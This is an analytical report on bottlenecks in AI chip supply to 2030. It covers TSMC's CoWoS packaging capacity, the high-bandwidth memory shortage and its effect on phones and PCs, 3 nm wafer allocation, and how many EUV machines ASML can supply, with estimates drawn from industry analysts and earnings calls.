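TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so analysts estimate it, usually in wafers per month. Epoch AI takes its year-end figures for 2023 to 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce. For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000 to 140,000, a June estimate first published in Taiwan's Economic Daily News. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a September digest of a TechNews report, gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000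 by 2028. The 2027 figure has the weakest basis, since Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) attributed it in July to "market chatter".

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth in capacity | Growth needed in compute per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | 1.0 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
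| 2026 (estimate) | about 130,000 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 2027 (reported) | at least 200,000 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |

The growth factors use the midpoint of each range. The last column, 2.5 divided by the growth in capacity, is the factor by which computing power per packaged wafer would have to rise from the year before for total supply to keep growing 2.5 times a year. This assumes that TSMC does all the packaging and that AI chips keep the same share of it.

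TSMC has not published totals for its CoWoS capacity, but TrendForce reports that in May 2026 the company forecast growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow 19-fold over those five years, so 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022. That fits well with 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023, so the 2027 figure is at least plausible.

Year-end figures slightly overstate the problem, because a year's output depends on average capacity during the year. If capacity rises steadily between year-ends, it averaged about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 54,000 in 2025, and would average 100,000 in 2026, 165,000 in 2027 and 230,000 in 2028. Using these averages, compute per wafer had to rise by a factor of only 1.2 in 2025, but would have to rise by a factor of 1.5 in 2027 and 1.8 in 2028.

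The switch from the H100 to Blackwell gives a rough idea of how much better chips can add to the supply of compute. If each logic die takes up 800 mm² of interposer and each memory stack 110 mm², the parts on an H100 cover about 1,460 mm² and those on a Blackwell chip about 2,480 mm², or 1.7 times as much. Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast, so compute per unit of interposer area rose about 1.5 times in roughly two years, or 1.2 times a year. At that rate, the planned CoWoS capacity would let the supply of compute grow about 2.0 times in 2027 and 1.7 times in 2028. Rubin may bring a bigger gain because it also moves to a denser process node.

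### Who uses the capacity?

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's CoWoS supply went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It put the total supply at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers by drawing a straight line between the year-end figures and adding up the months from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, when chips shipped in 2025 were packaged.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI divided its estimates of chip sales by the number of good packages per wafer. For example, if a wafer holds 15 packages and 97% of them work, a million chips need about 69,000 wafers. Nvidia and AMD also hold unsold chips, so Epoch AI added the change in those stocks, which it inferred from their accounts. It assumed that half of the unfinished chips had already been packaged. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so it ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and took the median.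 The four companies' combined share was more than 90%.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in May 2026, mostly agree with the annual figure once we account for timing. In these estimates, the four designers took nearly all of the supply in late 2024 and early 2025, but only about 80 to 85% after TSMC had expanded. The annual figure includes the tightest months. If the four took 97% in the first half of Epoch AI's 12-month window and 82.5% in the second half, their average would be just under 90%. The small remaining difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

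The drop in the four companies' share is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it seems. If they used 82.5% of 70,000 wafers a month, they used about 58,000. That would be 77% of TSMC's capacity if the true figure was 75,000, but 89% if it was 65,000. Other companies may also have bought the rest, in which case the packaging lines were still full.

Competition for packaging is growing too. AI agents run much of their work on ordinary server processors (CPUs), some of which now need CoWoS. In August, Morgan Stanley expected this demand to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). A wafer of CPUs adds very little to the count of H100-equivalents, so AI chip supply could grow more slowly than CoWoS capacity.

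### A forecast that was much too low

In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC would have 88,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity by the end of 2026, up only 26% in a year. It expected Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs to grow more slowly and US export controls to cut sales to China sharply. DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely, with TSMC, Amkor and the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor all expanding.

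The DIGITIMES forecast implied a capacity of about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, which matches later estimates. For 2026, however, TSMC's capacity would be about 130,000 wafers a month, nearly 50% higher than DIGITIMES expected. The forecast's main error was underestimating demand, since customers wanted more than even this higher capacity could supply.

TSMC was also unable to close the gap between supply and demand as quickly as it hoped. In October 2025 its managers declined to give a figure for CoWoS capacity in 2026 but said they were working hard to narrow the gap, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. Nine months later the chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described packaging as a limit on customers' growth.

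This record is a reason to treat the plan for 2028 as provisional. TSMC can add packaging lines fairly quickly when customers commit to buying the output, so a two-year forecast mainly reflects how much demand people expect when they make it. If 260,000 is too low by the same proportion as 88,000 was, capacity in 2028 would be about 380,000 wafers a month, and would grow about as fast that year as it did in 2025 and 2026. The 2028 figure could also prove too high if orders for AI chips weaken.

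### How short was packaging in 2026?

In June, TrendForce reported an estimate by institutional investors that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of the year. TrendForce itself expected the severe shortage to start easing by 2027, partly because other packagers were taking some orders.

TSMC sounded less optimistic a month later, when Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Wang (2026) reported the same remarks for DIGITIMES in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still in short supply, along with TSMC's two newest process nodes.

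The estimate and Wei's statement are compatible. If a 20% gap means TSMC can meet 80% of demand, closing it would raise output by 25%, provided there were enough memory and logic dies. Closing a 10% gap would raise output by only 11%. Either increase would matter a lot to a customer whose order TSMC had cut, but both are small compared with growth of 2.5 times a year.

Estimates of the gap also depend on what counts as demand. Customers who expect a shortage have reason to request more than they need, and several may be planning to serve the same users. Wei joked in July that he believed what each customer told him, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore discounts their combined requests and checks its customers' progress in building data centres. If the investors' estimate relied on customers' requests without a similar discount, the real gap was smaller than 20%.

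Chip manufacturers have some interest in describing their products as scarce, since that supports prices and reassures investors. But Wei even welcomed Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. A company with idle packaging lines would hardly praise a competitor's product. The remark also suggests that, for at least some customers, packaging was running out before wafers.

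CoWoS supply was still tight as of TSMC's most recent earnings call, on 15 October, and the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said TSMC was planning capacity with its suppliers well in advance (黃, 2026, *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*). TSMC also expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). That forecast was about TSMC's chips in general, so packaging could still get easier to buy while wafers get harder to buy. However, it makes a quick end to the packaging shortage look less likely than it did in June.

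Reported price increases also suggest that packaging capacity is still tight. At the end of October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited TrendForce as saying that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for CoWoS. TSMC hadn't confirmed this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *TSMC Plans Up to 20% CoWoS Price Hike, Squeezing AI Chip Makers* (2026), which relays a post by the analyst Beth Kindig, dates the increase to 2027. Chen's *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (2026) reports that other packagers had begun raising prices by July.

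Even a 20% increase in the price of packaging probably wouldn't reduce demand much. Packaging and everything else except memory together make up only about a third of the cost of an AI chip's components, so the increase would add less than 7% to that cost, and an even smaller percentage to the price of a finished chip.

### What slows expansion?

Packaging lines need specialised machines for placing, bonding, grinding and testing. In July, Chen reported that the machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and in October Tom's Hardware reported eight months. Equipment makers were still waiting in July for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders, and some feared that the wait would delay deliveries.

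Because of these lead times, TSMC has to settle most of its 2027 capacity by early spring of that year. Chips that ship by the end of the year have to go through packaging by early November. If the machines take seven months to arrive, TSMC must order them by the start of April, or by the start of February if they take nine. It also has to install and test them, so the real deadlines are earlier. A sudden rise in demand that summer would come too late to add much to the year's output.

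Equipment seems to have become harder to get during 2026. In July, Huang told analysts that TSMC didn't foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion plans. In October, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the call, he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply but said TSMC was preparing for this with its suppliers.

Money looks like less of a problem. TSMC planned capital spending of $60 to $64 billion in 2026, with 70 to 80% going to advanced process nodes and 10 to 20%, or $6 billion to $13 billion, going to packaging, testing, masks and some other items. It also plans 13 factories in Taiwan over the next several years for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging, and its Arizona site will include packaging plants.

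Substrates could hold back output even if TSMC gets all the machines it wants. TSMC's head of packaging warned in August that substrates could run short. If they do, extra wafer capacity would only produce more unfinished modules.

### How much can other packagers add?

TSMC's packaging partners will add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, according to an Economic Daily News estimate that TrendForce cited in June. That would bring the industry's total close to 200,000, with nearly a third of it outside TSMC. The estimate doesn't break out the shares of individual partners such as ASE and Amkor. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast a similar split, with 1.3 million wafers of capacity for the whole of 2026 and 28% of it, or about 31,000 wafers a month on average, for CoWoS-like packages from companies other than TSMC.

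The partners probably add less to the supply of leading AI chips than those shares suggest. TSMC's partners sometimes do only the last step, mounting finished modules on substrates. If the estimate includes production lines that do only this step, adding it to TSMC's capacity counts the same packages twice. Some outside capacity also serves a separate market, since SJ Semiconductor has had orders from Huawei. DIGITIMES expected only around 8% of high-end AI chips for data centres to use CoWoS-like packages in 2025, although Amkor had won some orders from Nvidia.

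More orders have moved to these companies since then. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described how shortages at TSMC were pushing customers towards other chip factories and packagers. AsiaAI.FYI named Amkor and UMC as beneficiaries in September. This extra capacity matters most in 2027 and 2028, when TSMC's own growth is due to slow. Suppose the other companies can package 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and double that each year, while TSMC follows its reported plans. The industry's total capacity would then grow by a factor of 1.7 in 2027 and 1.5 in 2028, compared with 1.5 and 1.3 for TSMC alone.

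Intel's contribution is harder to add to the total because EMIB-T has no full interposer, so its capacity can't be compared directly with CoWoS wafers per month. Intel is aiming EMIB-T at custom chips for customers such as Google and Amazon, but Google has already considered CoWoS as a backup for its TPU due in late 2027. An analyst asked Wei in October whether TSMC would take on such work if a rival couldn't deliver. He didn't answer directly, but said that getting customers' products to market was TSMC's first priority. If Intel runs late, those TPUs could need the same CoWoS lines as Nvidia's chips.

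## Why is high-bandwidth memory so scarce?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make and uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Only three companies make it in large volumes, and they built almost no new factories in the years before demand took off. In 2025, HBM replaced packaging as the tightest limit on AI chip output.

### How memory makers build a stack

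An HBM stack has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die that passes data between them and the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how memory makers build one. The maker forms through-silicon vias, the same vertical connections that interposers have, in a DRAM wafer. It then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier, thins it from the back and adds solder bumps on both sides. The top die doesn't need vias because nothing sits above it.

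The maker then cuts up the wafers and stacks the dies. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the maker must place each die within a few micrometres of the right spot. SK Hynix melts the solder throughout the stack in one step and then fills the gaps with resin. Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately, which takes longer.

Yield falls as stacks get taller. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, the yield is 92% for 8 layers (0.99⁸), 89% for 12 and 85% for 16. Real yields are lower, because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over many. Patel and colleagues think making the dies causes even bigger losses than stacking them. One difficulty is getting enough power through the vias to the upper layers. SK Hynix used nearly six times as many vias in its HBM3E and reduced one of the voltage losses by up to 75%.

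Stacks also have a height limit, because the top has to be level with the processor beside it. The industry-standard limit recently rose from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer. A stack of 12 dies and a base die therefore has about 60 micrometres per layer, including the solder, and a stack of 16 would have about 46. Thinner dies bend and break more easily. Bonding copper directly to copper would remove the solder gaps, but memory makers have repeatedly postponed it because good yields are hard to achieve.

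### Three times the silicon

Micron said in August 2026 that HBM3E takes about three times as much silicon as the same capacity of DDR5, the current ordinary memory (ServeTheHome, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026) gives the same ratio.

Figures for older products suggest where the factor of three comes from. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix's DDR4 memory stored 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 only 0.16, largely because the vias take up space. HBM3 therefore needed 1.85 times the area to store the same amount of data, before yield losses. If HBM's yield is 62% of ordinary memory's, the factor rises to 1.85 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.

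Better yields could therefore add a lot of supply without new factories. Samsung's HBM4 yield has reportedly risen from about 60% to nearly 80% in six months, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026). That would give about a third more usable stacks from the same number of wafers.

Newer generations of HBM make supply harder to expand. HBM4 doubles the number of data connections to 2,048 and the number of memory banks (sections that can work independently) to 256 per die. In October, Samsung told investors that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will need larger dies and more steps to make the metal wiring, which will limit supply (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*). Samsung also makes the base die of its HBM4 on a 4 nm process, which uses some advanced logic capacity.

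A Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM4 in 12-layer stacks contains 96 DRAM dies. If HBM takes three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, the same silicon could have made 864 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 GB each. The shortage spread beyond AI because HBM uses wafers that could have made memory for other products. A company that moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM produces nearly 7% less memory in total.

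### How memory became the bottleneck

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Their share had jumped in the first quarter of 2025, as packaging was becoming easier to get. Nvidia's share rose from about 45% in early 2024 to more than 75% in late 2025.

The four companies' share rose partly because Chinese buyers had to leave the market. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks worth about $1.4 billion to China. New US export controls then closed off most of that market. They covered loose stacks, but Chinese customers could still buy some less powerful chips with HBM inside. Patel and colleagues described a network that sold such chips so that buyers could remove the memory and reuse it.

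The rising share is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because the four companies' share would have risen even if they had bought no more HBM than before. But their demand was also growing quickly. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Customers also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

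Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic stayed at 13 to 14%. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, memory's share was 48 to 56% at the start of the period and 60 to 67% at the end. If all the costs are off in the least favourable way, these ranges overlap. However, many of the same errors probably affect both quarters, so the increase is more certain than either figure.

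Much of the extra spending went to more memory per chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, twice as much as the H200. If memory was a little over half of component spending in 2024, spending on HBM rose 2.7 times, from about $12 billion to $32 billion, while spending on everything else doubled. Sales of computing power grew about 2.5 times a year over the same period, so the cost of memory per unit of compute rose only slightly.

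### Why new supply takes years

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make about 95% of the world's memory chips, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a July 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. All three have reason to fear building too much capacity. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, and manufacturers lost money that year.

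Patel said in March 2026 that the memory companies had responded by not building new factories. Memory prices began to reflect demand from AI only in 2025, and the companies took another three to six months to start construction. A factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expected little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, buying more machines won't help much because the companies have nowhere to put them.

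Companies can convert existing lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but they need extra equipment to make the vias. Micron has also bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips. *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*, moomoo's summary of Micron's June results call, lists slow permits and a shortage of skilled workers among the other obstacles. The research firm IDC (2026) says the big producers are also deliberately putting profit ahead of volume.

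Long-term contracts make it less risky for memory makers to add capacity. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Samsung has signed multi-year contracts with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more and wants to cover 60 to 70% of its 2030 capacity this way. Micron has 26 agreements that oblige customers to pay even if they don't take the memory. It expects about $150 billion from them, according to Wallstreetcn's account of its results call on 30 September, and customers have already committed $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits. But the contracts leave less memory for other buyers, and customers have already committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output.

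All three companies are spending heavily:

- SK Hynix plans at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) of capital spending in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025.
- Samsung plans 76.8 trillion won for its chip division in 2026, which includes logic as well as memory.
- Micron plans about $25 billion for the six months from September 2026 and more for the following six. Most of the increase will pay for buildings.

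SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, twice its minimum capital budget for the year. It could afford to spend more, so the main limits are construction time and caution about future demand.

In September, TrendForce cited industry estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 HBM wafers a month at Samsung and the same at SK Hynix. Micron had 40,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and might reach 100,000 by the end of 2026. At the midpoints of these ranges, Micron's expansion would increase the three companies' total by about 14%. If memory per H100-equivalent stays the same, HBM output has to grow 2.5-fold a year for compute to keep growing at its recent pace. Even Micron's doubling would fall short, unless each wafer also yielded more memory.

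HBM also competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers. Micron said much higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap between its profit margins on HBM and on ordinary DRAM. This implies that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable, so AI chip companies can't count on getting more wafers unless they pay more.

### Phones and computers

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). Patel estimated in March that the price of the 12 GB of memory in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150, and that more expensive storage chips would add about $50 more to Apple's cost per phone.

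Makers of cheap phones suffer more because memory makes up a larger share of each phone's cost and their margins are thinner. Patel said analysts had seen Xiaomi and Oppo halve their production of low-end and mid-range phones. SemiAnalysis expected worldwide phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027.

Other evidence suggests a milder effect. The research firm Omdia said in August that phone prices had been rising since late 2025, but still expected consumer electronics to contribute to the chip industry's growth in 2026 (Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*). CSIS notes that Dell had expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20%, while the retailer Best Buy said customers were still buying. Higher prices can keep revenue growing even as companies sell fewer devices. Micron's consumer business, for example,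 earned an 88% margin while shipping less memory than in the previous quarter (Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*).

PC makers are also considering modules with half the usual number of memory dies. Ke estimates that these would slow tasks that depend mainly on the delay before data arrives by less than 10%, but bandwidth-limited tasks by 40 to 60%.

Lower phone sales free up only a modest amount of capacity for HBM. If people bought 300 million fewer cheap phones, each with 4 GB of memory, the wafers for that 1.2 billion GB could instead make 400 million GB of HBM, enough for about 1.4 million Rubin GPUs. That is less than twice the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026.

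Apple wants permission to use Chinese memory, which could leave other memory makers with more wafers for AI. China's CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but the Pentagon lists it as linked to China's military. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron oppose opening the market to Chinese suppliers.

### When will the shortage end?

The table shows forecasts from October 2025 to October 2026. SK Hynix's first two forecasts come from Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025) and Roach's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026). Samsung's come from Chen's *Samsung* (2026) and Kwon. CSIS quotes Intel's chief executive.

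| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | October 2025 | HBM tight through 2027 | AI demand is growing too fast |
| Intel's chief executive | early 2026 | no relief until 2028 | the industry needs new factories |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | HBM short through 2027 | all three suppliers have almost nothing left to sell |
| IDC | June 2026 | beyond 2027 for some types of memory | AI demand, and producers limiting supply |
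| SK Hynix | July and October 2026 | worst in 2027, lasting to 2030 | demand will outgrow even the new factories |
| Samsung | July and October 2026 | worse in 2027, still tight in 2028 | factories take time, and HBM dies are getting larger |
| Omdia | August 2026 | until at least 2027 | HBM is complex, and equipment is scarce |
| Micron | September 2026 | tighter in 2027 and 2028, no end in sight | planned factories can't keep up with demand |

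In nine months, SK Hynix pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage by three years. The longest forecasts come from companies that sell memory, which benefit when customers expect a long shortage because those customers are more likely to sign contracts early. Outside analysts mostly give the earliest date the shortage could end, so their forecasts don't contradict the companies'.

Unless demand falls, a shortage through 2027 looks very likely because few new factories can open before then. The forecasts for 2030 are much less certain because they depend on demand several years from now, which memory makers have misjudged before.

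Some investors expect a glut of memory rather than a shortage. In July, Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) reported that a rally in memory stocks had stalled over fears of oversupply. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared AI spending would slow.

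A glut could follow because all three companies are responding to the same high prices, so their factories will open at around the same time. Some current demand may also be temporary. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by traders and large manufacturers, who could stop buying and use up their stocks once they expect prices to fall. Long-term contracts would shift part of the loss from memory makers to customers, who would have to pay for memory they didn't need.

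A shortage in 2027 could easily turn into a glut in 2028 or 2029. Matsuoka models one scenario in which prices return to normal from 2028 and another in which the shortage lasts until 2030, and considers it a serious possibility that demand for memory bandwidth will peak around 2028. If new factories caused the glut, it would help AI chip companies, because memory would no longer limit their output. If a cut in AI spending caused it, the supply of compute would probably grow more slowly despite the cheap memory.

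### Using less memory

Nvidia can make more GPUs from the same supply of DRAM dies by using shorter stacks. TrendForce reported in September that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to ship it more 8-layer HBM4 in place of 12-layer. Eight of the shorter stacks would give a GPU 192 GB instead of 288 GB, so the same number of dies would supply 50% more GPUs. Bandwidth would stay the same if the connections ran at the same speed, but each GPU would have less room for caches and could serve fewer users at once.

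Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would save more silicon but lose far more speed. Patel estimates that HBM4 delivers 20 to 40 times as much bandwidth as DDR5 along the same length of a processor's edge, so a chip using DDR5 to generate answers would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel also doubts that many customers want slower models, even for long agent tasks, because the most valuable work is usually urgent.

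Software can reduce the need for memory too. Matsuoka calculates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, needs about 750 GB for its weights in 8-bit form. That takes ten H100s or three GB300s. Storing the weights in 4 bits would halve the memory needed to about 375 GB, or five H100s, though it can make the model less accurate. Developers can also compress the caches or move rarely used parts of the model to slower memory, which adds delays.

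These savings may not last. Matsuoka assumes the memory traffic needed per token falls by 30% a year, but warns that the decline could slow to 15% because cache compression is already close to its theoretical limit. Patel and colleagues also point out that developers tend to use any spare memory for larger models and longer tasks.

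## How many leading-edge wafers can be made by 2030?

Logic dies were the easiest part of an AI chip to get in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that factories worldwide made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3 to 5 nm nodes in the twelve months that supplied that year's chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of them. They could have doubled their supply if the makers of phones, PCs and other products had given up about 14% of theirs (12 ÷ 88). An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so its designer can pay far more for a wafer than a phone company can.

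To get these totals, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90% of the market. TSMC alone makes roughly 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month. The 12% is probably a little low because Epoch AI didn't count the unfinished chips that Google and Amazon were holding.

### Too many customers at 3 nm

Until 2026, AI chips and the newest phone chips mostly used different production lines. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell on versions of its 5 nm process, while Apple took most of the 3 nm wafers in 2025. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm, as do most of the CPUs, switches and network chips that Nvidia sells with Rubin.

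TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) notes that most high-end phone and PC processors hadn't yet moved to 2 nm, so their makers were competing with AI chip companies for the same 3 nm wafers. They had few alternatives, because Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nm and companies finalise most chip designs one to three years before production. TSMC was building new 3 nm factories as fast as it could. In April, TrendForce expected the world's 3 nm capacity to exceed its combined 5 and 4 nm capacity by the end of 2026.

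Nvidia will get most of this capacity because it ordered early. Patel puts its share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers at around 70% in 2027. Nvidia signed non-cancellable orders, and may have paid deposits, well before Google and Amazon did. TSMC also checked whether the makers of circuit boards and memory could support such large volumes, and found that Nvidia had already booked supply from them.

Google ordered its TPUs late. According to Patel, who pieced this together from supply-chain data, it raised its orders several times in six weeks during the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. Google's own models then became much more popular and it asked TSMC for more, but TSMC could offer only 5 to 10% extra for 2026.

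Outbidding other customers has also become harder because TSMC doesn't allocate wafers on price alone. Patel says TSMC prefers to give extra wafers to server CPUs because it expects steadier demand for them than for AI chips. He doesn't expect TSMC to push Apple out of 2 nm either, though it might give Apple slightly fewer wafers than ordered. Apple has most of the 2 nm output in 2026 and will have close to half in 2027, after which its share should fall quickly. The first customer for A16, the next variant of 2 nm, makes AI chips.

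### Factories take longer than data centres

In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the growth in demand "insane". *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports Wei as saying that TSMC was speeding up its expansion but was short of equipment for advanced chips, and that the equipment makers blamed a shortage of components. He still expected supply and demand to balance eventually, because the industry wouldn't want a third painful year in a row.

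A leading-edge factory takes two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. A factory that TSMC starts in early 2027 will open in 2029 or early 2030, and its first wafers will take about four more months to become finished AI chips. TSMC plans 13 factories in Taiwan, but any that aren't under construction by about the end of 2027 won't contribute much in 2030.

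TSMC can afford to build new factories, but each one needs EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated the parts of the AI supply chain are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. Leading-edge lithography has a single supplier, so it scores the maximum of 10,000 (100²), compared with 8,100 for advanced packaging and about 4,200 for HBM.

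### From EUV machines to gigawatts

Patel expects ASML to be the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 he worked out how many of its EUV machines it takes to make enough Rubin chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. Those chips require about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.

A 3 nm wafer has about 70 patterned layers, and about 20 of them need EUV. At one exposure per EUV layer, the 55,000 wafers made at 3 nm need 1.1 million exposures. The DRAM and 5 nm wafers bring Patel's total to about 2 million, so they average around five exposures each.

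Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so one machine does

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

and a gigawatt needs about 3.4 machines. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

The world already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to about 700. If all 700 were used for AI chips, they could make 200 gigawatts' worth a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output.

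The nearer-term limit is much lower. Patel's interviewer used 150,000 wafers a month as a rough guess for 3 nm capacity. If that's right and Nvidia gets 70% of the wafers, it will have 1.26 million a year, enough for about 23 gigawatts of Rubin.

The machines cost little compared with the data centres that use their chips. Three and a half of them cost around $1.2 billion, roughly 2% of what Patel thinks a gigawatt of AI data centre costs, and they last for many years. Akimitsu argues that when an input makes up only a small part of the final cost, the main danger is losing the supply altogether rather than paying a higher price.

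ASML can't expand quickly because so few people know how to make the parts. In each machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin, which give off EUV light. About 18 mirrors made by the German company Zeiss guide the light to the wafer. The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that accelerate at up to nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer has to line up with the last to within about 3 nanometres. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on the optics. Making 65 machines a year takes about 1,200 mirrors, and making 110 takes about 2,000.

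### Is 75 wafers an hour too low?

ASML rates its NXE:3800E machine at 220 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure, and some customers have reached 230. At 220 wafers an hour, making a gigawatt of AI chips would take 1.2 machines, and the limit for 2030 would be almost 600 gigawatts a year instead of 200.

Some difference is normal, because older machines are slower and a layer that needs more light than the rating assumes takes longer to print. We can compare both speeds with the industry's actual output to see whether these effects could explain so large a gap.

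Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026) says ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. Subtracting those from the middle of Patel's range leaves roughly 230 machines at the start of that year. The leading-edge logic wafers in Epoch AI's estimate needed up to 20 exposures each, or about 67 million in total. The last column shows how many DRAM wafers, at five exposures each, would fill the machines' remaining time.

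| Wafers an hour | Exposures a year, 230 machines | Left over after logic | DRAM wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 136 million | 69 million | 1.2 million |
| 220 | 399 million | 332 million | 5.5 million |

Only the first row is plausible. Patel says the memory makers may get to a million wafers a month, so even the three largest together couldn't use 5.5 million. Chipmakers would hardly be queuing for more machines if the ones they had stood idle for most of the year. Some exposures also went to chips that this calculation leaves out, so the true average may have been a little above 75, but it was far below 220.

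The average should rise by 2030, because more than half of the machines will be less than five years old by then. Patel left out speed improvements to keep the calculation simple.

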